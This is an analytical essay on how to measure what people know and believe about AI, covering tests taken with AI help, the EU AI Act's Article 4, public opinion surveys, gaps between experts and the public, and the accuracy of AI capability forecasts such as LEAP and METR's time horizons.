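Banning AI makes no sense if the purpose is to find out how well someone works with it. Peh and colleagues have worked out what happens to a test when candidates may use an AI. They assume that a candidate who can do the human part of a task passes. One who can't falls back on a shortcut that takes little effort and none of the skill, such as sending in the AI's answer unchanged. The success rate of the best such shortcut is the task's AI floor, c. If F is the probability that the candidate can do the human part, the probability of passing is

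P = c + (1 − c)F

This is the three-parameter model from item response theory, with the AI's success rate in place of lucky guesses.

Suppose c and F are both 0.5. Then P = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Of 100 such candidates, 75 pass, 25 of them only because of the AI. A pass therefore no longer shows that a candidate had the skill, though a failure still shows that they lacked it.

The loss can be calculated exactly. Statisticians measure how precisely a question locates a person's ability by its information, which is the squared slope of the curve of P against ability, divided by P(1 − P). The floor makes the slope 1 − c times as steep, and it also makes 1 − P equal to (1 − c)(1 − F). After cancelling, the task keeps this share of the information it would have without a floor:

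(1 − c)F / P = 1 − c/P

With c = 0.5 and P = 0.75, the formula gives 1 − 0.5/0.75, or one third, so three such tasks provide as much information as one without a floor. The next table applies the formula to weaker and stronger candidates.

| AI floor | Share kept if F = 0.1 | Share kept if F = 0.5 | Share kept if F = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 66% | 90% | 94% |
| 0.25 | 23% | 60% | 73% |
| 0.50 | 9% | 33% | 47% |
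| 0.90 | 1% | 5% | 9% |

The loss is greatest for weak candidates, so a test with a high floor is worst at showing who needs training. The last row also gives an idea of what happens when people take an ordinary knowledge test at home with a chatbot. Suppose the chatbot answers 90% of the questions correctly and people use it whenever they don't know the answer. For someone who knows half the answers, the test would then need 228 questions to be as precise as a 12-question test taken without the chatbot.

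Before any candidate sees the task, testers can estimate the floor by running the shortcut many times with the same model. If all n runs fail, they can be 95% confident that this shortcut's success rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n). That bound is about 45% after five failed runs and falls below 10% only after 29.

In late October 2026, Peh and colleagues did about 700 such runs while designing 16 questions and a short starting-level check for their own test. Many familiar ways of making a task harder did not stop the AI, which got a multi-step calculation right in all 5 runs and noticed two conflicting figures in all 10. Small changes in wording could affect the results a lot. When the team added six facts to one task without changing what a person had to do, the AI made its usual mistake in 4 in 10 runs, down from 9 in 10. A testing company therefore can't rotate questions by changing a few details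 and assume the new versions are equally safe.

The team then applied its grading rules to 155 runs on 12 questions in which the AI's answer was submitted unchanged. One run passed, on a version that the team has since revised. Another 85 reached the basic level, and 69 fell below it. Passing was possible, since simulated careful candidates passed five of the six questions they tried.

A rate of one in 155 is encouraging but probably too optimistic. The team had revised its questions against this same model until copying failed, and another model may succeed more often. These runs also used the simplest shortcut. Ten of the 16 questions had originally held up against plain copying through the work itself, and only three of those held up against stronger shortcuts in every condition. No human candidates took part. The team also keeps the questions secret and has a commercial interest in the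 test, which will have certified levels from Proficient to Expert.

Several questions have a second part to guard against gaming. After the candidate submits the work, the software switches off the AI and the candidate answers short questions about what they submitted. Peh and colleagues cite research on programming students in which about a third struggled to explain their own code, including many whose code had passed every test. The follow-up questions catch people who never read what the AI wrote. They may also favour fluent readers and writers, as the team acknowledges. Someone who reads the AI's work carefully before submitting it could also answer well without having improved it.

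### Jobs, certificates and Article 4

How much people try to game a test depends on what they gain from it. Markus and colleagues suggest using objective tests for personnel decisions, where job candidates have an obvious reason to use every shortcut. People in compulsory training, such as the AI course with a quiz for Texas officials, have a weaker motive, which is to finish quickly.

In the European Union, the law has also created a market for certificates. Since February 2025, Article 4 of the AI Act has required companies that provide AI systems and organisations that use them to act on their staff's AI literacy. The original version went further and required them to ensure it. Provimedia's *AI Literacy under Article 4 of the EU AI Act* (2026), a page from a training company, tells employers that a certificate is voluntary but "serves as practical, dated proof".

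That page describes the law before an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026. The European Commission wanted to drop the direct duty on companies, but the European Parliament refused, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The current text, reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires companies to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" of their staff and others who operate AI for them. The measures must take account of people's knowledge and experience, the setting, and those affected by the AI. But the article now states that companies need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justifies the change on the grounds that a strict duty did not suit every organisation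 and burdened small ones in particular.

Article 4 therefore doesn't require anyone to pass a test. A certificate can help an employer show that it offered training, and for that purpose it hardly matters whether the official guessed or copied her answers from a chatbot. An employer that only wants to comply has little reason to pay for supervised tests or new questions. If her department also uses the certificate to decide who may approve AI purchases, it is relying on a score that nobody had a reason to protect against guessing or copying.

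## What does the public believe AI can do?

Opinion polls would be a very good way to find out what the public believes AI can do, but most of their questions have no right answer. Hardly anyone cheats on a poll, because respondents have nothing to gain by it. Pollsters also weight their samples to resemble a whole country, whereas developers have mostly tried AI literacy tests on students and online volunteers.

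Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39% of Americans think AI does more harm than good. That is an attitude, so it can't be scored for accuracy, and neither can comfort with AI. CBS News' *Poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* found Americans more comfortable with AI proofreading than with AI making medical diagnoses, but someone could believe that AI diagnoses as well as a doctor and still prefer the doctor.

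Asking people about their attitudes toward AI is also a poor substitute for asking what they think it can do, because one can change without the other. In 2023, 40% of Americans told Gallup that AI did more harm than good, and almost the same share said so in 2026. Over those three years, the share who said AI drives worse than people fell by seven points, and the share who said it gives worse medical advice fell by five.

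### Looking up answers in a database

The Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults in August 2025 and published the data, which *How do people think AI works?* (2026) reanalyses. One much-quoted question, which has a right answer, was what AI is actually doing when it responds to a prompt.

| Answer | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
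| Guessing what words should come next, based on patterns it learned (correct) | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer that a human writes in the background | 6% |

The shares add up to 100%, so respondents apparently couldn't say they weren't sure, and some must have guessed. If the guessers picked evenly among all four answers, guessing added at most 6 points to each, because only 6% chose the human in the background. If they first ruled out that answer and picked evenly among the other three, up to 63% of respondents could have been guessing, which would add 21 points to each of the three. In that case, the share who really believe in the database could be as low as 24%, and the share who know the right answer as low as 7%.

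The wording also makes the database answer attractive. Many chatbots now search the web, and in a survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 86% of chatbot users said they use them to search for information. A chatbot that searches looks up pages and then writes its own reply from them, so "the exact answer in a database" is still wrong, but respondents may have picked it as the closest description of what they see on the screen. "Guessing" may also put people off because it sounds like a criticism, although students did no better on the similar GLAT question, which uses the more neutral "predicting".

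An experiment could show how much the wording matters, as one did for the survey question about evolution. Half the respondents would get the original question, and the other half would get a version that asks about a chatbot with web search switched off and says "predicting" instead of "guessing".

The survey's question about how AI learns to write has a similar weakness. Of the respondents, 39% chose the correct answer, that it read huge amounts of text, while 33% thought programmers had written rules and 23% thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions. That last answer is wrong as a summary but partly true, because AI companies pay people to write example answers for the later stages of training.

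Both questions are about how AI works. *How do people think AI works?* argues that people who think a chatbot draws on a database of verified facts are likely to trust it too much. That is plausible, but the percentages don't show it, because a person can be wrong about the mechanism and still have a good idea of how often the answers are right.

### Knowing the word and knowing the fact

In the same survey, 51% of respondents knew what it means for an AI to hallucinate. Another 21% thought it means the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% thought it means the AI gets overwhelmed by too many questions. *How do people think AI works?* concludes that the other half of the public doesn't know AI can make things up.

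*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this claim is overstated. In October 2025, the researchers asked 2,519 American adults how much they agreed with several statements about AI's errors. Most of the statements did not use the word "hallucinate".

| Statement | Right | Neither agree nor disagree | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even when an AI gives a definitive answer, it might still be wrong (true) | 74% | 20% | 5% |
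| If AI is connected to the internet, it will never make things up (false) | 68% | 24% | 9% |
| AI may give you a wrong answer when you ask it a fact (true) | 66% | 25% | 9% |
| With a well-written prompt, AI will always tell you the truth (false) | 51% | 31% | 18% |
| AI only makes things up when someone uses it in a bad way (false) | 49% | 36% | 15% |

Only 47% of the same people agreed that they had heard AI can "hallucinate" or make things up. Many people evidently know the fact without knowing the word, so the Searchlight question was partly a vocabulary test. Asking what "LLM" stands for (large language model) also tests vocabulary, since people can know to check a chatbot's references without knowing the abbreviation. In April 2026, 34% of Americans knew what it stood for, according to YouGov (2026). The share was 60% among Gen Z and 18% among baby boomers.

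The statements in the table are among the few in any public survey that a tester can mark with confidence, because one example is enough to disprove "always" or "never" or to prove "might". But this wording also makes them easy, since a cautious person who knows nothing about AI would agree that it might be wrong. On average, 70% of people were right about the two true statements and 56% about the three false ones. Part of that difference may come from people who tend to agree with whatever they read.

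The middle column is also hard to interpret. Some of those people probably don't know, while others may not want to commit. A "don't know" option would have separated the two groups.

### What people picture when they hear "AI"

What people believe AI can do depends on which AI they have in mind. In February 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults for the first type of AI they thought of. About three in ten named chatbots, or a particular one such as ChatGPT (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *What do Americans think AI is?*). The next most common answers were robots and science fiction (8%), including "The Terminator", and images and videos (7%). Pew's full results also include search engines (3%), virtual assistants (2%), and driverless cars (under 0.5%).

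Chatbots were therefore the most common answer, but far fewer than half of respondents gave it. If a pollster asks whether AI makes things up, one respondent might think of ChatGPT and another of a robot vacuum cleaner, so they can give opposite answers and both be right. Hardly anyone thinks first of a driverless car when they hear "AI", but asking whether AI drives well will bring one to mind for many.

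Pollsters can reduce the confusion by defining AI first, but their definitions describe different systems. Eom and colleagues began with the examples of self-driving cars, face recognition in photo apps, and film recommendations, and described generative AI separately later. Until 2025, Pew gave recognising speech and pictures as examples of AI before asking people how much they had heard about it. Pew dropped this introduction in 2026, so that year's result is not strictly comparable with earlier ones.

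Pew also used to quiz people on where AI is used in everyday life. In a 2023 report, only a small percentage of Americans could identify those uses accurately. Such questions made sense when most AI worked out of sight, in spam filters and shopping sites. But they test whether people can spot AI, not whether they know how well it works. In 2026, Pew told respondents that some thermostats, doorbells and vacuum cleaners use AI before asking whether they owned one.

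For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, Second Raven asked 500 American adults in October 2025 whether they agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. An AI interviewer then asked what they had been thinking of when they answered. Overall, 50% agreed and 20% disagreed, but answers varied with how people had interpreted the question. Among those who had thought only about effects on individuals, 62% agreed and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who had also considered society, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

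Second Raven concludes that what people had in mind entirely determined their answers. The study can't show that, because the interviews came after people had answered. Somebody who dislikes AI may bring up job losses to justify an answer they have already given. But if the interpretation is even partly right, poll results could change substantially without anyone learning anything. For example, raising the share who think about society from 36% to 60% would lower agreement from 50% to about 43%.

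### How often is "sometimes"?

In May 2025, researchers from Google and the Ad Council Research Institute asked 1,503 American adults how often generative AI makes mistakes. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that 70% answered "sometimes", "often" or "very often", 18% said "rarely", and 2% said "never".

Only "never" is clearly wrong. Two people who both believe that a chatbot gets 5 of every 100 answers wrong may describe this differently, one as "rarely" and the other as "sometimes", while a third person who says "sometimes" may be thinking of 40 in 100. It is also unclear whether respondents should consider the share of answers that are wrong or how often a user gets a wrong one. With a 2% error rate, any single answer is very likely to be right, but somebody who asks ten questions a day will get a wrong answer about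 every five days and could reasonably say "rarely" or "sometimes". The 70% is therefore good evidence that most Americans know generative AI makes mistakes, but it doesn't show whether they have any idea how often.

The researchers asked about five kinds of mistake, and 30% of people said AI never makes typos or grammatical errors, while 11% said typos happen often. "Never" is strictly false, but it is nearly right and more useful to believe than "often", since chatbots rarely make these errors.

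Answers also varied with people's feelings about AI. With other factors held equal, people who were very or extremely concerned about AI had 4.55 times the odds of saying it makes mistakes often or very often, compared with people who were not concerned. People who considered AI very or extremely useful had about a quarter of the odds of those who considered it useless. Knowing about AI's mistakes may well worry people, but worried people may also choose a stronger word for the same error rate.

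The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked how much of the time people can trust information generated by AI. In March, 49% said "only some of the time" and 27% said "hardly ever". Trust is more than an estimate of accuracy, since a person who knows that 95% of answers are right but can't tell which are wrong might sensibly say that they can hardly ever trust an answer without checking it. If the responses are read as estimates of accuracy, and "most of the time" means more than half, three-quarters of Americans appear to think that AI is right half the time or less. That would be a serious underestimate for the everyday questions people ask chatbots.

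Asking respondents for a number would avoid most of this. A survey could ask, "Out of 100 answers to questions like this one, how many would contain a factual error?" Some respondents wanted such figures. When Kelley and colleagues asked what else they would like to know about generative AI, one replied, "What % of errors are found?"

### AI compared with professionals

Some pollsters ask about specific tasks. In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,122 American adults how capable AI was at ten tasks compared with people who do them professionally (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The table shows six of the tasks.

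| Task | AI is better | About equal | AI is worse | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 42% | 23% | 22% | 12% |
| Creating software | 29% | 24% | 27% | 20% |
| Conducting scientific research | 24% | 20% | 39% | 17% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 20% | 21% | 43% | 17% |
| Driving cars | 16% | 15% | 54% | 14% |
| Conducting therapy | 11% | 14% | 58% | 17% |

These beliefs are about capability, but they are still hard to score as right or wrong. "Creating software" could mean fixing a reported bug or completing a freelance project, and Claude Fable 5 later did very well at the first and badly at the second. People who answered "better" and people who answered "worse" could each cite a test in support. For driving, the answer depends on whether the respondent is thinking of a robotaxi or of a car that helps its driver stay in lane.

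The order of the tasks may be more informative than the percentages, because people who disagree about what counts as "better" can still agree that AI is further ahead in translation than in therapy. A researcher could run current systems on all ten tasks and check whether the public's order matches the results. This would measure discrimination without requiring calibration, though only roughly, since there are just ten tasks.

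YouGov also asked how capable AI would be in ten years. Researchers can only score such answers later, as with the public's forecasts in LEAP, a panel survey about the future of AI.

YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* (July 2026) reported that 44% of Americans considered AI better than humans at questions that require factual knowledge, and 18% considered it worse. For complex reasoning, 33% considered it better and 28% worse, and for creativity the figures were 25% and 37%. On all three, heavy users of AI were more likely than people who rarely or never used it to say AI was better.

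Surveys whose questions have correct answers provide little evidence that AI users understand it better than other people. In the Searchlight data, 27% of regular users knew that AI predicts the next word, compared with 28% of all respondents. Users did slightly worse than non-users on hallucination (49% against 52%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Kelley and colleagues found no reliable link between using generative AI and believing that it often makes mistakes. Daily users were more likely to know what "LLM" means, but only by seven percentage points (41% against 34%).

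Heavy users may rate AI higher because they have seen it succeed, or they may use it because they already thought highly of it. Heavy users and other people may also be rating different products. In Pew's survey, 44% of adults used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini and 6% Claude, and some of these people will have paid for stronger versions. Someone who uses a strong model and someone who has only seen a bad AI summary in search results could both be right about the AI they know.

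### Why a gap with experts is not public error

Reports on public opinion often compare the public with experts and treat the difference as a measure of what the public gets wrong. Suppose a chatbot writes 80% of letters correctly. The public's average estimate is 75% and the experts' is 90%. The gap is 15 points, but the public is off by only 5 and the experts are off by 10. In general,

public estimate − expert estimate = public error − expert error

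The gap equals the public's error only if the experts are exactly right.

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe et al., 2024) compared the expectations of 1,100 members of the German public with those of 119 academic AI experts. Each participant saw a random 15 of 71 statements about what AI will do or be within ten years. They rated each statement on a six-point scale from "will not happen" to "will happen", which the researchers converted to run from −100 to +100.

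| In ten years, AI... | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| independently drives automobiles | 60 | 69 |
| can optimize itself | 58 | 45 |
| learns faster than humans | 42 | 61 |
| independently writes scientific articles | 19 | 44 |
| is more intelligent than humans | −6 | 18 |
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 |

On average, experts rated the 71 developments as more likely than the public did (25 versus 13). But the public gave higher ratings than experts to several impressive abilities, including writing scientific articles. Petrova (2026), in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, notes that the answers date from early 2023. AI agents have since solved important open problems in mathematics, so the public's higher expectations of AI in science may prove more accurate. However, the ten-year forecast period has not ended, and people could disagree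 about what counts as "independently".

The numbers are also less precise than they look. Only about 25 experts rated each statement, so an expert average could easily be off by 20 points. The gap on scientific articles is only slightly larger than that, while the gap on destroying humanity is 56 points. The ratings are not probabilities, and the public's −20 might mean that most people had no idea and chose a point just below the middle. Brauner and colleagues warn against reading too much into the absolute ratings, because experts' forecasts tend to be only slightly more accurate than other people's.

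Other gaps concern values. Second Raven cites Stanford's AI Index for 2026, in which 73% of experts expected AI to have a positive impact on jobs, compared with 23% of the public. Respondents could take "positive" to mean higher productivity or keeping their own job. An AI researcher and a translator who agree about what AI can do could reasonably give different answers.

Some questions about AI have no known correct answer. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults on how likely it was that some AI system already had subjective experience, such as feeling pleasure or pain. The median answer was 1% among researchers and 5% among the public. For 2100, the medians were 70% and 60%, and overall the two groups' forecasts did not differ significantly. No one knows how to check either group's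 answers, so how closely they agree doesn't measure how accurate the public is.

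## How accurate are experts' beliefs about AI?

Experts' opinions alone don't show whether the experts are right. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, as Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* Some of them had to be wrong, but nobody could tell which.

Forecasts are easier to check because we eventually learn whether they were right, as long as they specify an outcome and a date. "AI will transform mathematics" is too vague to score, but "There is a 9% chance that an AI performs at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025" can be scored. AI systems did reach that level in July 2025, so this forecast gets a Brier score of (1 − 0.09)² = 0.83, far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have received.

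A forecast is only indirect evidence of what somebody believes about today's AI. The licensing official might know exactly what her chatbot can do but misjudge how fast chatbots will improve. Short-term forecasts depend more on beliefs about current AI than long-term forecasts do.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. The 169 participants were either experts on subjects such as AI, climate and pandemics or "superforecasters", people with a record of very accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups assigned to four AI results that later happened.

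| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

One unlikely result is weak evidence that the forecasts were wrong, since things with a 9% chance do happen, but four are stronger evidence. If the results were independent, the probability of all four would be the product of the numbers in each column, or about 1 in 500 for the experts and 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters. They weren't independent, because the same advances in language models probably raised all four. But the probability of all four can't be higher than that of the least likely one, which was 8.6% in the experts' forecasts and 2.3% in the superforecasters'.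 Bad luck is therefore a slightly more plausible explanation for the experts' results than for the superforecasters'.

The participants didn't underestimate technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 (experts) or $4.50 (superforecasters) per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

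Although the experts were more accurate on the AI questions, the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". The rules had an advantage because many questions were about things that change slowly or rarely happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, so a panel's median is a better guide than a typical member's forecast.

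### Two forecasts about biology

Experts can also be wrong about what AI will soon be able to do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters predicted when a language model would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments. Most thought this would happen after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then ran the test on language models and found that OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025, within months of the survey.

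In a later study, forecasters erred in the other direction. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three core laboratory tasks. It randomly assigned each novice to use either the internet alone or the internet plus several language models from mid-2025. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete all three tasks.

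| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 points |
| Median of 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 points |
| Median of 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

The actual percentages correspond to about five novices out of 76 and four out of 77, so the trial can't show whether AI helped or hurt a little. It does show that 27% was much too high, because four successes in 77 are compatible with a true rate of roughly 2% to 13%.

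The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, mainly because they expected so many novices to succeed without AI. The gap between their two medians is about the same as the superforecasters'. Their error therefore says more about their view of novices than about their view of AI. With only 17 virologists, though, even the ranking of the groups is uncertain. (The 30 biosecurity experts came in between.)

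### Slower with AI

AI experts made a similar mistake about programmers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, studied 16 experienced programmers working on 246 real tasks between February and June 2025. The programmers had contributed to the same large projects for five years on average. They listed their tasks first, and the researchers then randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each one.

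| Source of the estimate | Change in time with AI | A task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 62 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less | 76 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 80 minutes |
| Measured | 19% more | 119 minutes |

The outside experts had read a detailed description of the study and could earn up to $50 for an accurate answer. Under the payment formula, an expert who predicted 38% less time earned about $20, while one who predicted no difference would have earned about $49.

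The programmers' second estimate is the most surprising, because they had just done the work. They may have mistaken less effort for less time. Participants in the study of quick chatbot tasks also found the work easier with AI even when it took longer.

The 95% interval for the measured slowdown is wide, from 2% to 39%, but both expert forecasts are far outside it. Becker and colleagues examined 20 features of the study that might explain the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed. They warn against applying the result to other programmers or later models. These projects had very high standards, and only 44% of the programmers had previously used Cursor, the main AI tool.

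The warning was sensible. METR, which had run the trial, began a second one in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because people who didn't want to work without AI stayed away. Between 30% and 50% of the participants also said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. These choices probably hide some of the benefit, and METR thinks it likely that AI was speeding programmers up by early 2026.

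Newer models help more than older ones. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 did in eight hours. Nobody in the pilot worked without AI, so the result doesn't show how accurate the experts' 38% estimate would be today.

### Why too low on tests and too high on help?

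These trials measured what people achieved with a model's help, whereas a benchmark tests the model alone. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, describe it, recognise good advice and carry it out by hand. A model that answers every question correctly removes only some of these obstacles.

Requiring all three tasks to be completed also magnifies small misjudgements about each one. If the tasks were independent and equally hard, a 65% chance of completing each one would give a 27% chance of completing all three, while a 37% chance would give 5%. Forecasters may therefore have been less wrong about each task than the headline numbers suggest.

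Another likely reason is that experts judge difficulty by human standards, as people did with ChatGPT and school mathematics. Troubleshooting a virology experiment is hard for people, so experts expect it to be hard for a model. Routine laboratory work feels easy to people who have done it for years, which would explain why virologists expected 30% of novices to manage it without AI.

Progress has also been fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and most benchmarks are made of such tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. People who use benchmark scores to predict how well AI will do that sort of work will expect too much.

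However, this explanation rests on few cases. Different people made the two biology forecasts at different times, and some of the 77 may have raised their estimates too far after hearing that o3 had matched the virologists. Practical effects can also exceed expectations, as AI companies' revenue did in 2025.

### The AI Digest survey

In a survey by the website AI Digest, 421 people forecast what would happen in AI by the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results. The starting scores in the table include OpenAI's o3 where its result was available.

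| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, 1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

On the four benchmarks scored in percent, the median forecast was off by 10 points on average, compared with 30 points for a forecast of no change. This result is much better than the tournament's, but the forecasters had an easier task because they were forecasting one year ahead and already knew about ChatGPT and its successors.

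Predicting a model's score on a test is also not quite the same as knowing what the model can do, because the test may be flawed. The forecasters who said 40% for FrontierMath predicted the score correctly, but errors were later found in the test.

Their forecasts were less accurate outside benchmarks. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. The correct figure was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that gives only $19.2 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

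One question was about how much AI could help people cause harm with biology or chemistry. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of this risk from medium to high, and it did. Epoch AI concludes that forecasters underestimated how much models help non-experts, but forecasters overestimated this in Active Site's trial. Both findings can be true because some of the models OpenAI rated were newer than those used in the trial. The two studies also check forecasts against very different evidence, since one relies on a company's judgement of its own models and the other on the number of novices who finished.

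### LEAP and METR's time horizon

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025, should eventually provide a much longer record. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and the general public.

In April and May 2026, LEAP asked about METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete at a given success rate. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best model's time horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the median forecasts.

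| Forecast, at 80% success | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year when a model reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. This result passed the public's end-of-year forecast after 18 days and came within half an hour of the other two forecasts, with more than seven months left in the year.

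The experts' forecast for 2026 was reasonable given the long-run trend. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year means doubling about every seven months, which matches the historical rate of 210 days in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025). Their forecast for eight hours is harder to defend. At the same rate, a model at 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027, so the experts must have expected progress to slow sharply or have answered the two questions without comparing them. Starting from Mythos Preview's result, the historical rate leads to eight hours in February 2027.

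People who follow this measure closely also misjudge it. Cotra, who had come third in the AI Digest survey and now works at METR, forecast in January that the time horizon at 50% success would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. The best model was then at about five hours. By early March another had reached about 12, and she already considered her forecast much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Forecasts can also be too high. Greenblatt had seen a fairly strong case for very fast progress in 2025, perhaps to eight hours at 50% success by August, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5, which came out that month, at about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

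The time horizon is a rough measure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but that errors in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and in November it published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. If the tasks keep changing, it may be unclear in 2030 whether a forecast for that year was right.

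AI also solved a Millennium Prize problem earlier than LEAP's experts had thought likely. In August and September 2025, the panel estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of these problems (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). According to Bazir, experts gave 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by October 2026.

The public has generally expected slower progress than the experts. In LEAP's first three surveys, the public's median forecast was lower than the experts' in 71% of comparisons and higher in 21%. In the German survey, by contrast, the public considered several impressive abilities more likely than experts did, though the questions and experts were different. LEAP's public sample is also unusual because it consists largely of people who had been especially engaged in earlier studies. Expecting less than the experts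 has made forecasts less accurate for benchmarks so far, but would have made them more accurate in the laboratory and programming trials.

### A forecast about other people's answers

LEAP asked experts what percentage of its panelists would, in 2030, choose "rapid" over "moderate" or "slow" as the best description of AI progress. In the "rapid" scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The experts' answer, 23%, became LEAP's best-known early result, but it was misinterpreted as the probability they gave to rapid progress by 2030.

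Predicting what share of the panel will choose "rapid" is different from estimating the probability of rapid progress. Suppose one expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. Her forecast of the share is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24%. A second expert gives rapid progress only a 5% chance, but he thinks the panel is easily impressed and expects shares of 90% and 20%. His forecast is 0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 20% = 23.5%. Their forecasts are almost the same, although the first expert considers rapid progress four times as likely as the second does.

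After readers pointed out the problem, the institute corrected its report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Even with the correction, we can't tell what people believed, and some of them probably answered the simpler question by mistake. At least one panelist has said he did.

The institute chose the odd wording so that the forecasts could be scored. In 2030, people may disagree about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count the panel's votes. A survey could ask experts separately what they believe and how they expect the panel to vote.

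### Few outcomes and unusual experts

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, concludes that the field has too few resolved forecasts to judge calibration. The number of questions also overstates the evidence, because one advance in training can raise five benchmark scores at once, and a forecaster's judgment about that advance is then counted five times. Questions from different years and about different kinds of outcome would provide more independent tests than another five benchmarks.

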